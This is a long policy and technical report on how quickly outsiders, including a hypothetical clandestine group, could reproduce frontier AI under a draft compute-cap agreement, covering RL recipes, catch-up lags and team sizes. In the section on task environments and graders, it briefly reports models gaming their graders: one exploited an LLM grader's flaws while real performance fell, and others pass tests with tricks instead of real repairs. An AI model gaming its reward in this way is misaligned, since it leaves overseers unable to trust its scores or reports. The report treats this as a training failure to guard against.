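A pretrained model can solve some hard problems only occasionally. Reinforcement learning makes the successes more frequent. The model attempts each problem many times, a program called a checker or grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the higher-scoring ones. This works best when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known result or code that has to pass tests.

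*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how DeepSeek used the method to turn DeepSeek-V3 into R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned only from tasks with checkable answers. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Other teams tried to copy the method within weeks, and some published what went wrong, so this stage is a good test of how much people can learn from a paper.

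Chips were a small obstacle. Training R1 took 147,000 H800-hours, including R1-Zero and the preparation of example answers but not earlier trials on a smaller model. That is about 5% of the combined total for this stage and V3's main pretraining run. A thousand H100s could do the work in six days, and sixteen could do it in just over a year. At 20% to 40% utilisation, the training used between 1 and 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is at or just over the level above which the draft agreement bans post-training.

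### From scores to training signals

DeepSeek's method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case. Suppose the checker gives a reward, r, of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for following a set format.) The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

**A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group**

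The training signal, A, is called the advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Average reward | Standard deviation | A for a correct answer | A for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |

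When all the answers are right, or all wrong, none is better than the average and the group teaches the model nothing.

The program adjusts the model's weights to increase this quantity:

**objective = average of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A) − β × drift**

Here ρ is the probability that the updated model gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the model gave to that answer when it wrote it. Clip(ρ) is ρ limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Once the probability has moved that far in the desired direction, the program stops pushing it. The last term penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself, and its weight β is small (0.001 for R1). In practice, most programs calculate ρ separately for each token.

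An older method, PPO, normally estimates the expected score with a second model about as large as the first. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. When DeepSeek compared the two methods, PPO did considerably worse with one setting at the default used in most open-source programs, but nearly caught up once DeepSeek tuned it. Such details have misled researchers before. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier work which found that undocumented coding choices explained most of PPO's reported advantage over a previous method.

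### Copying R1 from the paper

About eight weeks after R1, a team from ByteDance and two universities published *DAPO* (2025). The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight pretrained model on which DeepSeek had also tried its method. DeepSeek's version scored 47 on the 2024 AIME. The team's plain implementation of GRPO scored 30, and four changes raised that to 50. The final run took half as many training steps as DeepSeek's, although each step required extra attempts.

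| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leave out answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clip limit | 38 |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + replace groups that carry no signal | 50 |
| DeepSeek's version | 47 |

The table has five steps because the team twice changed how it handled overlong answers. Each gain depends partly on the changes before it.

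The team got its biggest gain by making the program discard groups in which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, and keep sampling until the batch was full. Such groups teach the model nothing, and as it improves, it solves more problems 16 times out of 16. Leaving these groups in the batch would make the training signal noisier.

Another fault was that the program cut off any answer that reached the length limit and gave it a bad score, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. Training became much steadier when the team left these answers out. The team then added a penalty that grows as an answer gets longer within the last 4,096 tokens before the 20,480-token limit.

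The model's answers also became nearly identical early in training, a fault known as entropy collapse, which the team traced to the clip. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, but it can rise from 0.9 to 1. Unusual tokens, which might start a better line of reasoning, therefore had little chance to become more probable. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 and leaving the lower one unchanged kept the answers varied.

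Finally, plain GRPO gives each answer the same weight, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. As a result, long gibberish was barely penalised. Giving every token equal weight added only one point but made training more stable.

The team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper, and cited other groups that had struggled to match R1. The clip may be one of those details. The January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives ε as 10 for the first round of R1's own training and warns that a low value can make the model worse. At that value, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise to 0.11. DeepSeek had evidently met a similar fault and almost removed the limit. However, the revision gives no ε for the version based on Qwen2.5-32B. The two teams also used different length limits and each collected its own training problems, so it is unclear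 how much of the 17-point gap the clip explains.

DeepSeek published some of its failed attempts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the R1 report describes two approaches that the company tried early and abandoned. A team copying R1 could avoid spending time on them.

### Mistakes in the published formula

Copying a method exactly can also copy its mistakes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified two biases in GRPO within days of the DAPO paper.

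One bias comes from dividing each answer's signal by its length. If a wrong answer with A = −0.58 has 1,000 tokens, each token gets −0.00058, but if it has 10,000, each gets a tenth of that. The model therefore learns to make its wrong answers longer. This may explain part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many people had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and reports that training on wrong answers contributes significantly to it.

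The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. In the first table, this division multiplies the signal by about four when one answer in 16 is correct, but only by two when half are. When Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, wrong answers stopped getting longer and the model reasoned as well as before.

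They also found the division by length in several popular open-source PPO programs, where it did not match the published PPO formula. This mismatch existed before GRPO. Everyone who downloaded the programs, including experts, got an error that produced no warning.

### Recipes with different ceilings

The most thorough comparison of these methods is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s, mostly training a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

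**pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C₀ / C)^B)**

C is the compute used so far, C₀ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A team can make up for a poor C₀ or B by training longer, but not for a low ceiling. The formula for usable compute does not cover the case of a low ceiling.

Rounding errors caused one low ceiling. Reinforcement learning typically uses one program to write answers quickly and another to update the weights, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This discrepancy distorts ρ without causing an error message. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A novice team without that fix might have trained for months without getting past 0.52.

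But a team does not need every fix. When Khatri and colleagues removed the extra precision from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, though a larger model did worse. Removing any other single component mostly slowed training and left the performance ceiling nearly unchanged. They also compared three ways of scaling the advantage, including one without the division by the standard deviation, and found little difference, so the bias from that division, though real, probably did little harm.

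Small trials of reinforcement learning can mislead, as they can in pretraining. For example, small batches did better than large ones early in a run but worse later. Developers can address this by fitting a curve to the first part of a run and extrapolating. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

Repeating the whole study would take 17 days on 1,000 GB200s, or nearly three years on 16. A hidden group would not have to repeat it, because the paper lists all the methods combined in the final recipe, and other teams had already published them.

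### What the pretrained model already knew

Pretrained models already have some of the skill that reinforcement learning seems to teach. Liu and colleagues tested pretrained models before any reinforcement learning and found that all of them could solve mathematics problems. DeepSeek highlighted a moment in R1-Zero's training when the model stopped to correct itself, but the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 already did this in some of its answers.

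The template, the standard wording around each question, also distorts results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 on five mathematics tests when given the questions alone and 0.0 when given them in the template from DeepSeek's paper. If training starts with the wrong template, scores will rise dramatically even though the model is only recovering abilities it already had.

Leaked test questions can also inflate scores. DeepSeek says it removed about six million mathematics texts that shared ten-word sequences with test material, but acknowledges that it could have missed reworded questions. Neither problem much affects the comparison between the scores of 30, 47 and 50, because all three runs started from the same pretrained model.

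This makes the choice of model at least as important to a hidden group as skill in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model for 27 hours on eight A100s and reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A group can also download R1, which has already been through this stage, or train a smaller model on R1's answers. DeepSeek trained six models on such answers, using about 800,000 examples and no further reinforcement learning.

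### Task environments and graders

A group that wants to go further needs its own tasks and a reliable way to score them. Scoring takes some care even in mathematics. *DAPO* rewrote its problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check without interpreting a formula. If the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question asked for the sum of the three numbers in it, 19. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

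For more than 7,000 programming problems, DeepSeek could not get the contest sites' own tests. It had a language model write programs to generate candidate tests, then kept only the tests that accepted correct solutions and caught wrong ones. The paper includes the instructions DeepSeek gave the model, so an outsider could repeat this fairly easily.

For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used another model as the grader. In one experiment, the grader's scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit the grader's flaws. DeepSeek therefore used such graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round.

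Agents need an environment to practise in as well as a list of questions. For software repair, that means a working copy of a project, tools for changing it, and a grader that can distinguish a real repair from a trick that passes the tests. Each attempt also takes much longer to score, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 improved on V3 far less there than in mathematics. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 39.2 for V3. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, R1 scored 49.2 and V3 scored 42.0.

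Long tasks also make successes rare. If a model completes a task once in 100 attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success and so provide no training signal.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives a practitioner's account of training agents on one or a few chips. In a search agent, entropy collapsed at step 30. In another case, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Training on software repair collapsed, and the model still did not learn after several attempts to stabilise the training. Verma blames that failure on the model's size, 14 billion parameters, so it is little evidence about the importance of skill. Verma also complains that each research paper covers one piece of the work, usually on a bigger model and without the failures, so readers have to work out what to try first. The book is a self-published record of one person's projects, so it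 is modest evidence that papers alone are a poor guide for a small team. It also makes that problem smaller, because it is free and includes an index of failures by symptom.

Leading companies mostly keep their task environments and graders private, and these are now probably worth more than any unpublished change to the training objective. Outsiders can build some of their own. DeepSeek made bug-fixing tasks from public software projects that came with tests, and expected tool-use environments to be fairly easy to build. But covering many kinds of work takes a large staff, which is hard to hire in secret. A hidden group also couldn't compare its graders with a leading company's, so it might not know how far behind it was.

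### What the missing details cost

The gaps in the R1 paper delayed outside experts by about two months. The DAPO paper names more than thirty contributors, about half of whom worked on infrastructure, and ByteDance trains its own large models. The DAPO team knew to track the variety and length of the answers as well as the reward, and found that the final reward on the training problems often had little to do with accuracy on new ones. A novice team watching only the reward could have thought a run was going well when it would end at a score of 30, and might have blamed the pretrained model for the result.

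That team would have been stuck only until March 2025, when the DAPO team released its code, settings and 17,000 training problems. A newcomer who starts from that release gets all four fixes without having to understand them. The delay could be much longer for a team training agents, because Khatri and colleagues leave agents to future work and the best environments are private.

For mathematics and contest programming, a team using the best public recipe is probably no more than one large improvement behind the leading laboratories. The DAPO team passed DeepSeek's score in half the steps, so an unpublished improvement of similar size would mean an efficiency of about 0.5 at this stage. How much that affects the whole recipe depends on the share of compute, s, that the leading laboratory spends on reinforcement learning. If the efficiency at this stage is e and everything else is equal,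 then

**overall efficiency = 1 / (1 − s + s/e)**

For R1, s was about 5%, which gives 0.95. Developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI increased the amount more than tenfold between two generations of reasoning models. If s is now one half, the result is 0.67.

**For tasks with easily checked answers, missing know-how at this stage therefore reduces recipe efficiency to about 0.65 to 0.95 of what it would otherwise be.** For agents that work on long tasks, the loss could be several times larger, and a group without good environments and graders may reach a point where more chips would not improve performance.

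## How long outsiders have taken to reproduce frontier results

Outside experts working from DeepSeek's paper needed about two months to match R1's mathematics training. Reproducing a whole frontier model usually takes longer. Researchers call the time between a frontier result and the first comparable result by an outsider "catch-up lag", and they have measured it for several generations of models.

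### GPT-3 and its copies

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traced how similar models had spread since then. He studied nine models in detail, using public sources, his own estimates, and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. He counted a model as a replica only if it had the same architecture as the original and scored within 2% of it on the same tests.

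DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had trained a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. The first model equal to GPT-3 that outside researchers could download, with Meta's approval, was OPT-175B, which took 23 months. It only just counts as equal, because it scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests.

Both figures include long periods when nobody was building a copy. Cottier estimates that Meta's project took 78 days and that Meta published the model about four months later, so most of the 23 months passed before the work began. DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but Cottier thinks it had lacked the conviction that a much larger language model would be worth the money. After building Gopher, DeepMind did not announce it for a year, so anyone relying on public announcements in 2021 would have overestimated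 the lag.

Cottier ranked access to compute as the biggest obstacle, followed by engineering expertise. Data and ideas hardly mattered, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public. He estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range from 3 to 81, but he cautions that salaries understate how hard it is to find people who have trained large models. He also thought that money could replace some skill. He estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 by May 2022 with $2 million of compute, while a small team with moderate experience could have done it with $10 million. Inexperience therefore raised the compute bill about fivefold, though part of the increase came from paying more for hardware.

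Rethink Priorities also roughly estimates how much missing information hinders replication. The lack of ready-made training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, an independent research collective that had also set out to copy GPT-3, by about two months. A shortage of data and data-processing code delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. Publishing all of a model's settings saves a copier about 8% of the compute. These are guesses with wide margins (one to six months for the two-month figure), but few other estimates compare a well-staffed team with a less experienced one on the same task.

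EleutherAI stopped at a model of 20 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Sid Black, who contributed most to the training, told Cottier that the group could probably have matched GPT-3 with more chips, and later put the chance at 40% to 50%. But another participant replied to the study that EleutherAI could have gone further and chose not to. Either way, the case is poor evidence that the group lacked skill.

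Cottier acknowledges that many of his estimates could be several times too high or too low, that all his cases come from one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition. He finished most of the research in August 2022, before chatbots brought far more money and people into the field.

### From GPT-4 to the end of 2026

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test made of unfamiliar machine-learning problems.

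The next gap was much shorter. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 without publishing its method, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later. R1 matched o1-preview on several tests but did not fully catch up on WeirdML. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They consider the Chinese open-weight models of summer 2026 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay for. The claim about R1 is probably exaggerated, but a model can match another on tests well before it is equally useful.

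*How far behind are open models* describes a way to measure the lag using score thresholds on 17 tests, usually set every five percentage points. The lag is the time between a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, first passing a threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one. The method leaves out thresholds that no open model has reached, so it shows how dated the best open models are but can't show how long outsiders will need to match the newest closed model.

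Other groups look for the earliest closed model that matched a given open one. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, use broad indexes that combine many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, examines one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

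| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | general ability, one model | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
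| AISI | July 2026 | cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general ability, best open model | 3 months |

The lag for open models is longer on private tests, whose questions are not on the internet. This may be because developers of open models trained on leaked public questions or tuned their models to do well on well-known tests. But private tests can also make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a fault in the hosting can lower the score.

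Estimates of the lag differ even for the same model. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited web-page coding tests in which K3 beat the newest American models. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, while thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses six months. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found its cyber skills well below those of the newest frontier models. The lag also depends on the date of the comparison. K3's successor was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind a month later, because nothing better had replaced it.

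AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks that each test one skill. On simulated attacks with many steps, the lag was nearly seven months. For most of 2025 it had been six to ten months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu was strong at one difficult skill, building a complete working attack without human help, within five months of Anthropic announcing the first model that could do it. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their finding is close to Barry's estimate for the same model.

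These figures describe experienced companies with fewer chips than their rivals, so they are better evidence of the effect of having less compute than of inexperience.

### Small teams

Several smaller organisations have trained respectable models on clusters that a hidden programme might be able to assemble. The figures below are approximate. The compute column is based on 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, except for INTELLECT-3, where it is based on an assumed 20% utilisation.

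| Model | Developer | Chips | Length of training | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 1,024 H100s | 8 weeks | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | up to 4,096 GH200s | 6 million chip-hours | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | Arcee, an American start-up | 2,048 B300s | 33 days | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect, an American start-up | 512 H200s | 2 months | 5 × 10²³ (post-training only) |

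All of these runs would break MIRI's draft agreement, even INTELLECT-3, which would break its lower limit for post-training. None of the models matched the best closed models of its time, but they performed well for the resources used. Arcee had about 30 employees and spent about $20 million on its whole Trinity effort. It compared Trinity Large with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has the same total number of parameters and comes from a company thousands of times larger.

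A small team can still be experienced. The Allen Institute had trained two earlier generations of Olmo. Arcee had spent years adapting other companies' models and trained smaller Trinity models first. It also relied on an outside firm for data and on Prime Intellect for the cluster. Prime Intellect skipped pretraining by starting from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Zhipu. The Swiss project had a national supercomputer and the staff of two leading technical universities. These cases show that a thousand or so chips and a modest payroll are enough for experienced people. A hidden group would have to work without these suppliers and might also lack the experience.

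### Llama 4 and other disappointments

Money and experience don't guarantee a good result either. Meta had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips and had trained Llama 3 405B, the first open model to match GPT-4 on WeirdML. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Outside testers found them weaker than Meta's own figures suggested, and the version of Maverick that did very well in a popular public ranking differed from the one people could download. Meta delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the family, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model.

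Meta trained a leading model, but a year later it failed to do so again with more chips. It has not published a full explanation, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to lost know-how, bad management or an unlucky choice of design. Other developers have had milder versions of the problem. Epoch AI suggests that xAI probably used compute inefficiently in training Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Llama 4 is often used as an example of how much talent matters. It supports the weaker forms of that claim, in which poor execution wastes compute, more than the strong form. The Llama 4 models Scout and Maverick disappointed people who compared them with the best models of 2025, but they worked and were far better than OPT. Either would have satisfied a hidden group that needed a useful model but did not have to beat anyone.

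### Why outsiders lag

A developer that wants to match a rival has to notice the result, decide to copy it, find the chips, work out the method, prepare the data and run the training. Only some of that time comes from missing know-how. At DeepMind, the delay came mostly from deciding to copy the result. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model. If the lag is four months, that leaves about one month for everything else, unless the outsider had already started.

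R1 is different, because its final training was short and DeepSeek already had a suitable pretrained model. DeepSeek probably spent most of the 130 days after o1-preview working out the method, though it may have started before OpenAI's release. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, although DeepMind had released only limited information. In both cases the copiers knew that the result was possible, so they knew the effort was worthwhile.

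Compute also explains much of the lag. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. The two Chinese companies still used more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently had to test for themselves the ideas they copied from the frontier.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, saves outsiders some of this work. After DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, reaching a given score took several times less pretraining compute on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and at least a hundred times less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI thinks the saving across a broad range of tasks is more like several-fold, too little to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Smaller distilled models also score lower. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%,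 the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

Observers disagree about how much the latest Chinese models benefited from distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3's ability, while thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak cyber results, since a model trained on another's answers may do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere.

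A hidden group could distil from a downloaded model without anyone noticing. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to train another model to reason in the same style. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, at about 2 FLOP per parameter, so generating that output takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in two days at only 10% utilisation. To distil from a closed model, the group would need to open accounts with the developer. It would also have trouble surpassing the original model's general ability through distillation.

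### How fast the required compute falls

Time helps a group that is short of chips, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability keeps falling. Estimates of the annual fall vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall, which is typical of studies of pretraining, which compare how well models predict text. Estimates based on test scores are about sixfold. The highest estimates, 16-fold to 60-fold, measure catch-up directly by finding later models that reached an old score with much less compute, so they include savings from distillation, better data and post-training.

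The choice greatly affects how long an agreement stays safe. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1. The table gives the time until an equally good model needs only 10²⁴ FLOP (a month on 1,000 H100s) or 2 × 10²³ FLOP (a year on sixteen H100s).

| Annual fall in compute | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 2 × 10²³ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 | 4.8 |
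| 6-fold | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 60-fold | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Comparing a single pair of models can give an even higher rate. Epoch AI puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of its figure for o1. If steady progress had produced that tenfold reduction in 130 days, the annual rate would be more than 600-fold. The o1 figure is speculative. The first model of a new kind is also often wasteful, so part of the saving comes from removing waste, which can only be done once. The 16-fold to 60-fold estimates may have the same problem to a smaller degree.

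Better algorithms had been estimated to have made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together they saved a factor of 7.9, much less than the 21.7 they would have saved if their effects had multiplied. Even with other improvements from published work added, the total for small models was less than 100, far below the estimated 22,000.

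The explanation seems to be that some inventions save more compute as training runs grow. The one that saved the most was the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at an easy target loss and 29 at a harder one that took more compute. The other such invention was a 2022 correction to the advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, all the gains that could be accounted for multiply to 3,360, including a factor of 352 from moving to the transformer and 3.7 from the corrected advice.

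This gives inspectors little reassurance, because the clusters that it suggests benefit less from progress are much smaller than a clandestine programme's. The experiments used models of up to 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the draft agreement's limit. A group with 1,000 H100s would work at roughly the scale where the large gains appear, and the two inventions behind those gains are in standard textbooks. Dividing the total gain of 3,360 by the factors for these two inventions leaves about 2.6 for all other improvements. **A team that knew the two inventions and none of the smaller improvements would have a recipe efficiency of about 0.4**, before any losses from data or bugs. The estimate is rough, because it leaves out data selection, post-training and everything after 2023, and extrapolates over many orders of magnitude.

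The finding may matter more for the future. If progress depends partly on ever larger training runs, a cap on training would slow progress for everyone, including a group waiting for the compute requirement to fall. However, Gundlach and colleagues did not study distillation or reinforcement learning, the methods that have helped outsiders most since 2024.

### What the record leaves out

The lags above cover only groups that succeeded, which is the main difficulty with using them, as people often do, to estimate how fast a secret programme would catch up. Suppose ten groups try to copy a model, two succeed after six months, one succeeds after eighteen, and seven quietly give up. The published lags would average ten months, even though most attempts failed. Companies rarely announce abandoned models, and we know about EleutherAI's attempt because the group worked in public. Cottier was 85%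 confident that by 2022 only well-funded AI companies and their partners had built models like GPT-3, but he could not count the others who had tried.

The public record also omits secret successes. Gopher existed for a year before outsiders heard of it, and Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had trained similar models without telling anyone. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a score with private models well before they release one. The public lag therefore understates the real lag in some cases and overstates it in others.

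The successful outsiders also had help that a hidden group would lack. They could recruit openly, ask suppliers to fix a faulty cluster and discuss problems with colleagues elsewhere. Some of them could query the model they were trying to match and train on its answers. Moonshot and Zhipu had customers, whose use of a model shows where it fails. But the outsiders were trying to catch up with frontier models that kept improving. Under an agreement that stopped frontier training, a hidden group would be trying to match a fixed level of ability, and any models that developers had already released would still be available.

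Comparing Cottier's two delays gives a crude adjustment for inexperience. The lack of training code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as it delayed Meta. If the same ratio applied to other gaps in know-how, the two months that outside experts needed to match R1's mathematics training would become eight, and the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 would become about seventeen months. **An inexperienced group might therefore need two to eight months to fill gaps in a published method, and around a year and a half to work out a method that others have shown to be possible but kept secret.** The ratio comes from a single pair of teams, and both delay estimates have wide margins of error. EleutherAI's members also knew a lot about training language models and could ask anyone for advice, so novices working in secret would probably take longer.

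## How many specialists are needed, and how know-how reaches outsiders

An inexperienced group could shorten these delays by recruiting experienced people or getting their knowledge some other way. How hard that would be depends partly on how many people the work takes.

### Team sizes

The lowest estimate is in Cottier's study of GPT-3. He thought a team of four could match GPT-3 with $10 million of compute if they had two years of full-time experience between them. They would need to have trained language models with billions of parameters, and to know how to make training efficient and find bugs at that scale. In the projects he studied, about 40% of the team were infrastructure engineers, who look after the training software and the cluster. Cottier was 70% confident that his figures were roughly right, and he thought the compute could cost anything from $3 million to $30 million.

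In a recorded discussion in April 2025, OpenAI staff gave a similar number for a much larger model, estimating that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 with the company's current tools. A new model takes far more people. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the recording, quotes a remark that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, though in one press report the remark is about GPT-4.

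Retraining a model inside a mature codebase is much less work than training one without it. The five to ten people would have a working cluster, clean data, settings that had produced a good model, and training code that had been used for several. They could compare each stage of the run with logs from earlier runs and ask questions of whoever wrote the code. Several hundred colleagues have already contributed to those tools. A group without them has to write or assemble its own, and its first runs will turn up bugs that OpenAI fixed years ago.

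Finding those bugs can be hard even for the people who built the system. Before the GPT-4.5 team traced one fault to PyTorch's addition function, its members voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. According to Deciphr AI, fixing that fault cured several problems that had seemed unrelated. The team had begun preparing about a year before the training run started.

Public code gives outsiders part of the same advantage. A group that downloads the Olmo 3 code and data gets a system that has already trained a model slightly above the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It lacks the colleagues that OpenAI's small team had, so it would need more people than that team but fewer than a company starting from nothing.

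Author lists give a rough idea of the upper end of the number of specialists needed. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) counts the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and on OpenAI's o1. The table lists these counts alongside the other estimates.

| Work | People | What they started with |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of GPT-3 by 2022 (Cottier's estimate) | 4 | $10 million of compute, two years' joint experience |
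| Retraining GPT-4 (OpenAI staff's estimate) | 5 to 10 | OpenAI's code, data and cluster |
| Arcee's Trinity Large | about 30, the whole company | smaller models of its own, outside suppliers |
| DeepSeek's first large model, January 2024 | 86 authors | a company founded in 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 197 authors | DeepSeek's earlier models |
| OpenAI's o1 | 265 authors | OpenAI's code, data and cluster |

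The author lists overstate how many specialists the work needed. DeepSeek-V3's list includes 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance, leaving about 150 in research and engineering. Many of them were inventing methods that a later group could copy. DeepSeek marked only 18 of R1's 194 contributors as core, and 4 of the 39 on a model specialised in programming.

**A group that copies an open project on about 1,000 chips therefore probably needs between five and thirty technical staff, including a few who have trained a large model before.** The lower figure applies to a group that changes almost nothing. Even thirty people is a very small fraction of the thousands or more who can contribute to frontier research. The group may still fail to attract the few experienced people it needs, and more novices would probably not make up for their absence.

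### Where DeepSeek found its staff

The few experienced people need not come from a leading American laboratory. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a database of research publications, to trace the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers, and found past or present employers and universities for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American one, 31 of them for just a year. The list of American institutions includes Google, with one author, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

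OpenAlex's records of where people worked are based on their publications, so they miss any job that produced no paper. They also seem to mix up some authors with namesakes, because the American employers listed include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a maker of fuel cells. These mix-ups give people foreign careers they never had, so the share who trained entirely in China is probably higher than 55%.

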